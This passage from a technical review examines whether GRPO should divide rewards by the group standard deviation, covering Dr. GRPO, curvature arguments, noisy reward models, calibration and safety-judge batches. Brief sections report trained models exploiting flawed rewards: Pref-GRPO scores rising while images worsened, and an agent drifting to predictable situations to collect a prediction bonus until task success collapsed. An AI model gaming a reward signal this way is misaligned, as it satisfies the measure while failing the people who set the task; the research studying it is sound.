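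Bay and Yearick used the Big-Math success rates to estimate how much this matters for a realistic mix of prompts. They call a prompt extreme if the model solves it less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time. In the large-group limit, extreme prompts receive 13.9 percent of the total update with centring only and 24.7 percent with the division. The share for prompts with success rates from 40 to 60 percent falls from 22.8 to 17.5 percent.

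At G = 8, the shift is much smaller. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts whose starting success rates came from Big-Math, extreme prompts received 14.3 percent of the update with centring only and 17.0 percent with the division. Group size does not affect the centring-only weighting, so the difference between 13.9 and 14.3 percent is probably due to which prompts were in the sample. The rise from 14.3 to 17.0 percent is the better guide to training with groups of eight. All these shares rest on the assumption that the contrast is equally long for every prompt, which may not be true for a real language model.

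The same simulation tracked the prompts over 150 training steps. Instead of a language model, it used a separate policy for each prompt, with a single parameter that set the probability of a right answer. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 with centring only.

The result is limited because the simulation gives each prompt its own parameter. Progress on one prompt never helps or harms another, so extra weight on hard prompts doesn't slow learning on the rest. Also, σ is at most 0.5 for right-or-wrong scores, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. At an equal learning rate, the division would speed up learning even on evenly split prompts, which could explain part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.88. The simulation confirms that the algebra describes the dynamics of a simple learner, but experiments on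 language models are needed to test whether the division helps them.

### Bias among the groups that remain

Yang and colleagues showed that the group mean is a biased baseline once silent groups drop out. Their formulas also give the size of the bias. Among non-silent groups, the average share of right answers is

(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

For a prompt with a true success rate of 5 percent, the average success rate among groups that contain both successes and failures is 14.9 percent in groups of eight, almost three times the true rate. In groups of 64, it is 5.2 percent.

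With centring only, the consequences are milder than this suggests, because right answers to hard prompts lose almost nothing relative to right answers to medium ones. In non-silent groups of eight, the advantage of a right answer to the 5 percent prompt averages 0.83 instead of 0.95, a shortfall of 12.5 percent. At a success rate of 50 percent, the average is 0.44 instead of 0.5, a shortfall of about 12 percent. Nearly all of the shortfall in both cases comes from the harmless factor (G − 1)/G that separates the group mean from the leave-one-out baseline.

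The bias mainly affects wrong answers. On the 5 percent prompt, a wrong answer in a non-silent group gets −0.145 on average, where −0.05 would be ideal. The excess offsets the silent groups, where wrong answers get no penalty. Over all groups, the average is −0.044, again 7/8 of the ideal. Yang and colleagues state that the bias disappears when silent groups are included. With centring only, the expected update therefore still points along ∇p.

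The proposed correction uses the model's recent success rate to decide which prompts are hard. On those prompts, it strengthens the advantages of right answers and weakens the penalties for wrong ones, and it does the reverse on easy prompts. In the reported tests, adding it to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7, but this gain does not by itself show that bias was the problem. Centring rewards without dividing by the standard deviation already gives the right direction on average, so adding the correction to that method would change the objective.

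With the division, the shortfall depends on difficulty. In a very large group, a right answer to the 5 percent prompt would have an advantage of √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36. In non-silent groups of eight, right answers have an average advantage of 2.35, which is 54 percent of the large-group value. For a prompt with a 50 percent success rate, the average is 94 percent of the large-group value. Small groups thus remove much of the extra weight that the arcsine objective would give to rare successes.

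## The Dr. GRPO critique and the experiments that test it

The algebra shows how dividing by the standard deviation redistributes weight among prompts, but not whether this makes the model better or worse. Liu and colleagues made the best-known case against the division in March 2025. They named their corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

### The argument for removing the division

Liu and colleagues start from the goal of maximizing the model's average score over all prompts. They leave out GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers a reward model can judge accurately, but an automatic checker stays accurate however far the policy moves.

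The gradient of the average score is the centring-only update, which contains no σ. Dividing by σ reweights the prompts, so GRPO must be maximizing something other than the average score.

This argument is sound if one accepts the goal. In large groups with right-or-wrong scores, GRPO maximizes the arcsine objective instead. But an update can depart from the gradient of the average score and still raise that average, perhaps even faster. Adam-type optimizers, which are standard for language models, also depart from the gradient because they rescale each parameter's step separately. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether GRPO's departure does any harm.

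### Dr. GRPO's own experiment

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model (one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions), on competition questions from the MATH dataset. A checker scored each response 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five maths benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

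Dr. GRPO removes both the division by σ and *length normalization*, which divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. With length normalization, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized by 1/400 per token if it is 400 tokens long, but by only 1/1,600 per token if it is 1,600 tokens long. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones.

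Answers grew longer under both methods as the training score rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the score had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter than GRPO's. Liu and colleagues say that Dr. GRPO improves token efficiency while maintaining reasoning performance. They saw the same difference in length with a Llama-3.2-3B model that had been given extra training on maths text.

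Removing length normalization alone could have produced all of this. The experiment made both changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also provides little evidence that dividing by the standard deviation lowers accuracy, since the reported gain was in length. The paper's headline result, 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, comes from a separate run for which Liu and colleagues also chose the base model, prompt format and training questions.

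Nathan Lambert, reviewing several GRPO variants in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, wishes the Dr. GRPO and DAPO papers had compared final performance more thoroughly. His rule of thumb is that if a new reinforcement-learning method doesn't beat the baseline by about a factor of two, most of its success probably comes from tuning or other confounders. But he thinks removing the division by the standard deviation can make training more robust when easy and hard questions are out of balance.

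### Tests that change only the divisor

Mistral ran a cleaner comparison for *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models. It tried per-prompt scaling, centring only, and *batch scaling*, which divides every centred score in a batch by the same standard deviation. Mistral found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of answer length, and adopted batch scaling. The report shows the results as curves and doesn't give the model's size.

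Mistral had already replaced GRPO's length normalization with a version that weights all tokens in a group equally. Without the length bias, dividing by the standard deviation had no visible effect on response length, which suggests that length normalization caused most of the growth in the Dr. GRPO experiment.

The choice of problems may explain why the divisor mattered so little. Mistral had a model attempt each maths problem 16 times and removed problems it never solved or solved too often. Mistral then repeated the process with a stronger model and removed problems whose reference answers looked wrong. These steps cut the collection from 501,000 problems to 38,000. Problems of medium difficulty have similar standard deviations, so dividing by σ changes their relative weights only slightly.

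*Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, by a different team (Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues, 2025), did find a clear advantage for batch scaling over per-prompt scaling on six maths benchmarks. The team trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each. One training set had 5,000 easy problems, and another had 5,000 problems weighted towards the hard end of a larger collection. Both scaling methods used the group mean as the baseline. The paper presents the results as accuracy curves, without a table of final figures.

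Zihe Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of batch scaling to smaller, steadier updates, but this can be only part of the explanation. In groups of eight with right-or-wrong scores, any group with mixed scores has a σ of at least 0.331. The standard deviation of all scores in the batch exceeds 0.331 only while the overall success rate is between 12.5 and 87.5 percent. At 95 percent it is 0.218, so every group with mixed scores gets a larger update from batch scaling than from per-prompt scaling. Smaller updates are therefore a doubtful explanation on the easy problems, where scores quickly became almost uniform. Batch scaling weights prompts in the same proportions as centring alone, so this result gives some support to the Dr. GRPO objection to unequal weights.

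The same team also tested removing the standard-deviation divisor entirely, starting from scores normalized across the whole batch. Training became more stable and effective on the easy problems but changed little on the hard ones, where scores stayed spread out. Their explanation is that nearly uniform scores make the divisor tiny and the advantages huge.

That danger is much greater when the whole batch shares a divisor. If one of 1,024 answers is wrong, normalizing across the batch gives it an advantage of −32, whereas the lowest possible advantage in a group of eight is −2.65. The result is therefore more of a concern for shared divisors than for GRPO's per-prompt divisor.

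*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports the largest effect. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They normally trained without dividing by the standard deviation, and added that step in a separate test.

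| Model size | Divided by σ? | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | No | 85% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 60% | 86% |
| 3 billion parameters | No | 84% | 95% |
| 3 billion parameters | Yes | 86% | 96% |

The share of puzzles that the smaller model solved on all 32 attempts also fell, from 66 to 36 percent. Park and colleagues conclude that the division generally hurts final performance, but the larger model's average accuracy doesn't support that conclusion.

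The scoring rule probably explains much of the damage. An answer received 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct expression. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solved a four-number puzzle, so nearly all its scores were 0 or 0.1. In a group of four with two of each, σ is 0.05, and the division multiplies the centred scores by 20. In a group with two correct answers and two that are only well formatted, σ is 0.45 and the multiplier is 2.2. The formatting reward therefore produced advantages in the early groups as large as those for correctness, even though it was only a ninth the size.

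In the first 25 steps, the training score rose to 0.1 at the same pace with and without the division. After that, the model trained with the division gave much longer answers and its score stalled. To find the cause, Park and colleagues trained one model with only the positive advantages and another with only the negative ones. Training with the negative advantages alone reproduced the long answers. Lowering the probability of every token in a bad answer also makes the token that ends it less likely, so the model tends to keep writing after it has answered. A Llama model's answers also grew longer in this way.

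The division can thus affect answer length, at least when only a minor part of the score varies. The size of the accuracy loss is less certain because training was erratic. Some small models learned to earn the format point but never learned to solve the puzzles, and Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs from their main experiments. Part of the 25-point gap may therefore be due to chance.

### The curvature defence

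Ge and colleagues presented the main theoretical defence of the division in 2025 and expanded it in 2026. They accept that the goal is to raise the average score, and they claim that dividing by σ raises it faster.

The argument depends on *curvature*, which measures how quickly the slope of a function changes. The gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, so a long step through a region of high curvature can overshoot. If the curvature is never more than L, a standard safe step size is 1/L. A single step size for all prompts has to be small enough for the prompt with the highest curvature, which makes it smaller than necessary for prompts with lower curvature.

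Ge and colleagues work this out for a simplified model. Each possible answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its weighted sum. They also assume that each prompt has exactly one right answer and that the gradients are exact. Let pᵢ be the success rate on prompt i, σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), and X the largest norm of any prompt's feature matrix. Then

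curvature of pᵢ ≤ 4X²σᵢ²

The limit is X² for a prompt with a 50 percent success rate and 0.19X² at 5 percent. Success rates near 0 or 100 percent lie on the flat ends of an S-shaped curve, where longer steps are safe.

Taken alone, this limit would favour dividing by σ² rather than σ. But it applies only at the current point, and curvature can increase as a step moves the success rate towards 50 percent. Ge and colleagues therefore prove a second limit, for all parameters within a distance of σᵢ/X:

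curvature of pᵢ ≤ (5/2)X²σᵢ

The matching step size is 2/(5X²σᵢ), a constant divided by σᵢ, as in GRPO. The gradient of pᵢ has length at most 2Xσᵢ², so the step has length at most 0.8σᵢ/X and stays inside the region where the limit holds.

The analysis so far treats each prompt separately, but in a real model all prompts share parameters. Ge and colleagues deal with this by assuming *orthogonality*, meaning that the features of any two prompts are at right angles (XᵢXⱼᵀ = 0, where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are their feature matrices). An update on one prompt in the simplified model then leaves the answer probabilities for every other prompt unchanged.

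Under these assumptions, they prove a limit on how large the gradient of each prompt's success rate can remain. With n prompts and T training steps, the smallest expected squared gradient for prompt i under centring only is at most

2n(1 − pᵢ)X² / T

where pᵢ is the success rate at the start. With the division, the same limit holds after multiplication by 2.5 times the average σᵢ during training (strictly, the average of an upper bound on it). Averaged over prompts, the division therefore has the better guarantee if the average σ is below 0.4, which corresponds to a success rate of 20 or 80 percent. Below that value, 2/(5X²σᵢ) is longer than 1/X², the fixed step in the centring-only theorem.

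The theorem compares guarantees, and a better guarantee doesn't prove that training is faster. The assumption that different prompts have orthogonal gradients is a more serious weakness. Ge and colleagues measured the angles between these gradients while training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start but became increasingly coupled. Once prompts interfere, giving one more weight can lower the success rate on another.

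The 2026 version therefore adds a proof that doesn't need orthogonality, but the proof covers a modified method called IS-GRPO. This method samples prompts with probability proportional to σ and then divides their scores by σ. The two steps cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of the average score, as Liu and colleagues want. Because the proof relies on this cancellation, it doesn't support the unequal weights of ordinary GRPO.

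### How the defence fares in training

Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easier and harder parts of GSM8K, with groups of eight and three runs per method. The table shows accuracy in percent after 500 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt scaling | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
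| Batch scaling | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| Centring only | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

They tried five learning rates and reported every method at the rate that worked best for centring alone, so learning-rate tuning is unlikely to explain why per-prompt scaling did better. The methods were level for the first 100 steps. By step 300, per-prompt scaling led centring alone by about 3 points on the easier questions and 7 on the harder ones, and the gap then narrowed.

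Unequal weighting accounts for only part of the lead. Batch scaling weights prompts in the same proportions as centring only, and the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any constant factor. The two methods therefore differ mainly in step size, which under batch scaling changes with the spread of the batch's scores. This difference alone added 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 points on the three tests. Per-prompt scaling added another 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6. With three runs, chance could explain the 1.8-point gain on the harder questions, but it is less likely to explain per-prompt scaling's other two gains.

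The 2026 version also includes experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave mixed results. After training on the harder levels of MATH, the model's score on AMC, a school mathematics competition, was about 2 points higher with per-prompt scaling than with batch scaling, and about 6 points higher than with centring alone. Each method was run only once, and Ge and colleagues warn against relying on any single gap because the benchmark is small.

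The other 7B experiment used all levels of MATH, with three runs per method, and measured accuracy on the training questions. Accuracy was 86.1 percent with centring alone, 85.9 with per-prompt scaling and 85.4 with batch scaling, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the three were effectively tied. IS-GRPO reached 87.1 percent. The model could already solve 68 percent of the questions before training. Ge and colleagues say the three tied because few prompts still produced an update, and those few had similar success rates.

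That explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond the theorem. The condition on the average σ held throughout the 1.5B runs, including the first 100 steps, when the methods performed alike. It also held for almost all of the 7B run in which Ge and colleagues measured it. They acknowledge that the condition isn't enough for a visible gain and that σ must also differ among the prompts that produce updates. Some direct evidence supports the link between variance and curvature. Across prompts at the same point in training, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.41 with an approximate measure of curvature.

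### Whether the average score is the right goal

Both sides take the average score as the goal, but a developer may have good reason to care more about hard prompts. Suppose users can sample 32 answers and have a proof checker pick out a correct one. Raising the success rate per answer from 0 to 10 percent on a hard problem then raises the chance that at least one answer is correct from 0 to 97 percent. Going from 85 to 95 percent on an easier problem makes almost no difference to that chance, though it raises the average score by the same amount.

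This objection weakens the first premise of the Dr. GRPO argument, but it does not justify GRPO's formula, because dividing by σ favours very easy prompts as much as very hard ones. A developer who wanted to favour only hard prompts could maximize the average of log p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so each prompt's weight is 1/p, which is 20 at a success rate of 5 percent and about 1.05 at 95 percent.

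The average over the training prompts also depends on which prompts the developer collected. Mistral discarded 92 percent of its correctly formatted maths problems, mainly because they were too easy or too hard, and this changed the average far more than a moderate reweighting would. Such filtering is common in training, so it is hard to treat the original mix of prompts as the only correct objective.

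Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Dr. GRPO on several sets of questions. With the prompt format intended for Qwen's maths models, training on grade-school problems gave the best final results, nearly doubling accuracy on harder test questions. The weight a prompt deserves therefore depends partly on how much training on it improves answers to other prompts, which neither the average training score nor σ measures.

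### Why the experiments disagree

The effect of dividing by σ depends heavily on how widely σ varies among the groups that produce updates. With right-or-wrong scores and groups of eight, the largest σ is only 1.5 times the smallest nonzero one. The division did the most damage in Countdown, where groups of four could contain scores of 0, 0.1 and 1, and σ could range from 0.043 to 0.5, a factor of more than 11.

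But a wide possible range isn't enough to cause harm. The 3-billion-parameter Countdown model was trained with the same scoring rule and lost no average accuracy. Mistral also gave 0.1 for format and 0.9 for correctness, and saw no significant effect. Its starting models could already follow instructions, and its filter kept problems that a model could sometimes solve, so groups that differed only in format were probably rare. Harm seems to occur only when a model spends a long time in the stage where only the minor part of the score varies.

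The conflict between the maths experiments is harder to explain. Zihe Liu and colleagues found batch scaling better than per-prompt scaling, while Ge and colleagues found the reverse at 1.5 billion parameters, although both used groups of eight. Ge and colleagues compared several learning rates and trained only a small set of added weights. Zihe Liu and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their per-prompt runs may have been at a disadvantage. With groups this small, per-prompt scaling can change prompts' relative weights only slightly, so these details could easily determine which method performs better. Larger groups, in which σ can vary more, would give a clearer test.

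## Noisy scores in groups of nearly equal answers

Most of the experiments with right-or-wrong scores used automatic checkers, which seldom make mistakes. Reward models and rubric graders score on a scale, and their errors can be larger than the real differences between answers. A reward model might score eight equally good explanations of photosynthesis between 7.1 and 7.3. Dividing by σ turns those gaps into advantages as large as those separating a correct explanation from a wrong one.

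### Quality plus noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

where fᵢ is the answer's true quality and εᵢ is an error with variance τ². If the errors are unrelated to quality, the two variances add:

σ² ≈ Var(f) + τ²

The share of the variance that reflects quality is therefore Var(f)/(Var(f) + τ²). Dividing by σ rescales quality and error together, so it leaves this share unchanged. But it gives every group an advantage size of 1, whether the share is 99 percent or 1 percent.

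Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares a group whose answers differ widely in quality with one whose answers are nearly equal. The ranking figures hold if quality and error are both normally distributed.

| | Wide differences | Near-equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
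| Group standard deviation σ | 1.02 | 0.206 |
| Share of variance due to quality | 96% | 6% |
| Chance that the better of two answers scores higher | 94% | 58% |
| Advantage size, centring only | 1.02 | 0.206 |
| Advantage size, with the division | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups equal weight, although the second group's advantages are almost entirely error. Centring alone leaves the scores just as noisy but gives the second group a fifth of the first group's weight. In a batch with one group of each kind, error makes up 49 percent of the squared advantages with the division and 7 percent with centring alone.

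The comparison assumes that the errors are equally large on both prompts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that the division makes the gradient less noisy and training more stable by giving larger advantages to low-variance prompts, which it describes as the consistent ones. That can be right if prompts differ mainly in how noisy their scores are. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts, while the errors have one of 0.1 on the first prompt and 1.0 on the second. Centring alone then gives the noisier group 3.3 times the weight of the other, and the division makes the weights equal. Whether the division amplifies or dampens noise thus depends on whether the real differences or the errors vary more from prompt to prompt.

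### An ablation with a reward model

To test the division by the standard deviation, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model gave eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored their quality. In some runs, they multiplied the quality score by a diversity score, which favoured answers that differed from the rest of the group in wording or meaning.

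GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with a reference model's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, counts how many answers with different meanings a model gives to the same prompt.

| Training score | Divided by σ? | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | NoveltyBench, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
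| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception, a 0.9-point drop on Arena-Hard, is well within that benchmark's margin of error of 3 to 4 points. The 7-point gain when training on quality alone is uncertain because the two margins of error overlap slightly and each figure comes from a single training run. The division also accounts for little of the loss of diversity, since training on quality alone cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to about 2 with or without it.

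On maths problems with a right-or-wrong checker, dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 23.4 percent on four competition benchmarks with the division and 23.5 percent without it. Either way, it solved 53.4 percent of the problems at least once in 128 attempts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this contrast to noise, since the checker's scores contain none, but the range of σ could also explain it. In groups of eight, right-or-wrong scores keep σ within a narrow range, so the division can't change the weights much even if the checker makes mistakes. Reward-model scores don't restrict σ in this way. The researchers also didn't measure the reward model's errors. Because they kept a fixed penalty for drifting from the reference model, removing the division changed the strength of the advantages relative to that penalty. The experiment is good evidence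 that the division can hurt under a reward model, but weaker evidence that noise is the cause.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors push the model in different directions on different steps and partly cancel, so their main effect is to cause parameter changes that don't improve the model. But a reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, and its errors may follow a pattern, such as scoring long answers too high. Patterned errors push the model in the same direction at every step.

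*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in image generation. The reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged the small gaps between them, creating what the paper calls an "illusory advantage". Scores kept rising during training while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to an unnaturally dark style. The paper argues that shrinking the advantages would only slow this drift, because training would still favour the images that the reward model scores highly. If so, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would delay the problem but not solve it.

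As a remedy, *Pref-GRPO* has a judge compare the images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its score. These win rates spread out more than the original scores, but the method still divides them by their σ. A group whose comparisons were all decided at random would therefore also have an advantage size of 1. The remedy works only if the pairwise judge is more accurate on nearly equal images than the reward model it replaces.

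### Chance outcomes and overconfidence

Noise can also come from random outcomes, even when the judge is perfectly accurate. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a *proper scoring rule*, so stating the true probability earns the best average score.

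In the first experiment, a minimal model learned the probabilities for 20 categories of artificial question. With division by the standard deviation, it eventually predicted 1 percent for every category with a true probability below 50 percent and 99 percent for every category above that. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells, with laboratory results as the outcomes. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

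| | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, with the division | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| Calibration error, centring only | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy, with the division | 75% | 67% |
| Accuracy, centring only | 75% | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of 50 percent. PPO and the leave-one-out baseline, neither of which divides by σ, also produced well-calibrated models. Length normalization can't explain the gene results, because Bereket and Leskovec had turned it off.

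This happens because all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, and σ depends on that outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's predictions cluster around 0.7. Raising a prediction by 0.01 adds about 0.014 to its score if the event happens and subtracts about 0.033 if it doesn't. The event happens 70 percent of the time, so the expected gain (0.7 × 0.014) equals the expected loss (0.3 × 0.033), and the predictions stay around 0.7.

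Dividing by σ upsets this balance. The group's scores spread 2.3 times as widely when the event doesn't happen, and the division removes that difference. Both outcomes then push the predictions equally hard, up if the event happens and down if it doesn't. Since 70 percent of the pushes are upward, the predictions rise.

In general, let σ₁ be the group's standard deviation if the event happens and σ₀ if it doesn't. In large groups, the division makes training aim at odds of

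[p/(1 − p)] × (σ₀/σ₁)

instead of the true odds p/(1 − p). If the predictions cluster tightly around a value m, then σ₀/σ₁ is m/(1 − m). With a true probability of 0.7 and predictions near 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the predictions reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and so on up to the highest value the model can state. For a true probability below 0.5, the same process drives the predictions down.

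The bias therefore depends on the policy. If the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ₀ equals σ₁ and the division adds no bias. The bias appears when the predictions begin to cluster on one side of 0.5, and it grows as they move farther from 0.5. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in estimated advantages for the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and suspected that it holds for proper scoring rules in general. When predictions are tightly clustered, the pattern holds for every smooth proper scoring rule, because such a rule can reward the true probability only if its two slopes have the ratio m/(1 − m).

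In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They show that, with the division, training pushes the model's forecast towards each outcome's probability divided by that outcome's σ, rescaled to sum to 1. Depending on the σ values, this can make forecasts too confident, too cautious or tilted towards particular outcomes. They also trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. With both the logarithmic and the Brier score, the division made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same. These runs again erred towards overconfidence.

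When GRPO only subtracts the group mean, the randomness of the outcomes averages out. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that randomness into a consistent bias, because the standard deviation depends on the same outcomes.

### A small bonus when every attempt fails

In Wang's household-task experiments, dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the small coefficient on a bonus for better predictions. With a coefficient of 0.1, each step earned 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from the previous step. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the total bonus can't exceed 0.1, or 1 percent of the reward for success.

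That limit gave no protection, because the software never normalized the totals. In standard GRPO, four attempts at a task produce four scores. Wang's software treats every step as a separate sample and computes the mean and σ over all the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 scores. When every attempt fails, these scores differ only because of the bonus and a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions. The largest advantages in such groups were 7 to 9 after dividing by σ and about 0.1 without it.

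Advantages as large as 7 are impossible with one score per attempt. If σ is computed with divisor n − 1, the largest possible advantage is 1.5 for four scores and about 14 for 200. In a group of four failed attempts with one score each, dividing by σ would still cancel the bonus's small coefficient, but the advantages would be much smaller. The collapse may therefore have been so fast and complete only because the scores were pooled this way.

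The process reinforced itself. As the agent moved towards predictable situations, it succeeded less often, so more groups contained only failed attempts and the bonus gained still more influence. In one collapsed run, Wang removed the division and continued training, but success stayed at zero in all eleven later evaluations, since an agent that always fails has no successful attempts to learn from.

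To separate the effect of random noise from that of a pattern the agent can exploit, Wang replaced the bonus with random values of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The success rate ended at 23.4 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary GRPO and 1 percent or less with the real bonus. Another run kept the real bonus and the division by the standard deviation but discarded groups in which every attempt failed, and ended at 39.6 percent. Three runs of ordinary GRPO ranged from 39.1 to 51.6 percent, so the harm from random noise is probably real, but the shortfall in the filtered run could be chance. All these runs used Qwen3 models, and most conditions had only one run.

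### Hard prompt or measurement error

A prompt with low variance sometimes deserves extra weight. If a reliable proof checker accepts one of eight attempts, σ is lower than for an even split, but the success is real and the model can learn a lot from it. But when graded scores differ by no more than the judge's usual error, as when a safety classifier's scores fluctuate slightly on harmless prompts, the differences are more likely to be measurement error.

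Even with a right-or-wrong checker, σ may not distinguish real differences between answers from checker errors. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. Then 98 percent of accepted answers are right on a prompt that the model solves half the time, but only 34 percent are right on a prompt that it solves 1 percent of the time. A group of eight with one accepted answer has the same σ in both cases.

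The same ambiguity affects graded scores. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, σ is 0.206. Swapping the two values leaves σ unchanged, but quality then accounts for 6 percent of the variance instead of 94 percent, so no rule based only on σ can treat both groups correctly.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) nevertheless uses the variance of a prompt's scores as a rough measure of signal relative to noise. At each training step, its filter ranks the prompts by variance and discards those with the least. The paper reports better results in planning, maths, web navigation and coding. The filter may work well on average, but chance events in the agent's environment also raise the variance. With right-or-wrong scores, the filter discards groups with a single success before evenly split ones, so it can remove the hard prompts that dividing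 by the standard deviation would favour.

Separating quality from error requires more information, such as a second assessment of every answer. If the errors in the two assessments are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates Var(f), and half their average squared difference estimates τ². *STAR-GRPO* (2026) similarly uses paired assessments to estimate how reliable the scores are before normalizing them, then shrinks the advantages of unreliable groups. Setting a minimum value for σ would be simpler, but it would shrink the advantages of reliable and unreliable groups alike.

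In the film-recommendation study, Li and colleagues could measure the noise because several people had replied to each request. The earlier training method scored all the lists in a group against the suggestions of one randomly chosen person. The choice of person accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. Li and colleagues instead scored the lists against everyone's suggestions and kept dividing by the standard deviation. Their models matched the earlier method's 2,000-step validation score in 25 to 53 percent as many steps. Developers who can make the scores less noisy may not need to give up the division.

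Repeated scoring can't detect an error that both assessments share. If a reward model scores dark images too high, it will do so both times, so its scores will agree and the group will look reliable.

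## Safety and helpfulness judges that score different prompts

Suppose a developer trains on a batch in which a safety classifier scores responses to harmful requests and a helpfulness reward model scores responses to ordinary ones. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation puts the two judges on a common scale and also enlarges small score differences within each judge's groups.

### One batch of four groups

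Suppose a batch has four prompts with eight answers each. One prompt asks for a wedding speech, and the eight speeches vary widely in quality, so the helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 2.0. Another asks for the capital of Australia, and the eight answers are similar, so the scores have a σ of 0.2.

The safety classifier gives scores from 0 (harmful) to 1 (safe). When a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, seven of the eight answers score 1 and the other, which gives working instructions, scores 0, so σ is 0.331. When a user asks for a forged prescription, all eight answers decline. Their scores differ only by small fluctuations in the classifier's output that are unrelated to safety, so σ is only 0.01.

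| Group | Judge | σ | Share of total advantage size, with the division | Share, centring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speeches | Helpfulness | 2.0 | 25% | 79% |
| Capital of Australia | Helpfulness | 0.2 | 25% | 8% |
| Break-in, one violation | Safety | 0.331 | 25% | 13% |
| Forged prescription, all safe | Safety | 0.01 | 25% | 0.4% |

Dividing by the standard deviation nearly doubles the share of the group with the violation, which is probably what the developer wants, but it also multiplies the share of the all-safe group by more than 60. The violation counts 33 times as much as the jitter with centring only, but the same as the jitter after the division. The safety judge's total rises from 13 to 50 percent, and a developer who looked only at that total might not notice that half of it is now jitter.

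A group gains from the division when its σ is below the batch average, which is 0.635 here. So whether a violation gains or loses depends on the other groups in the batch.

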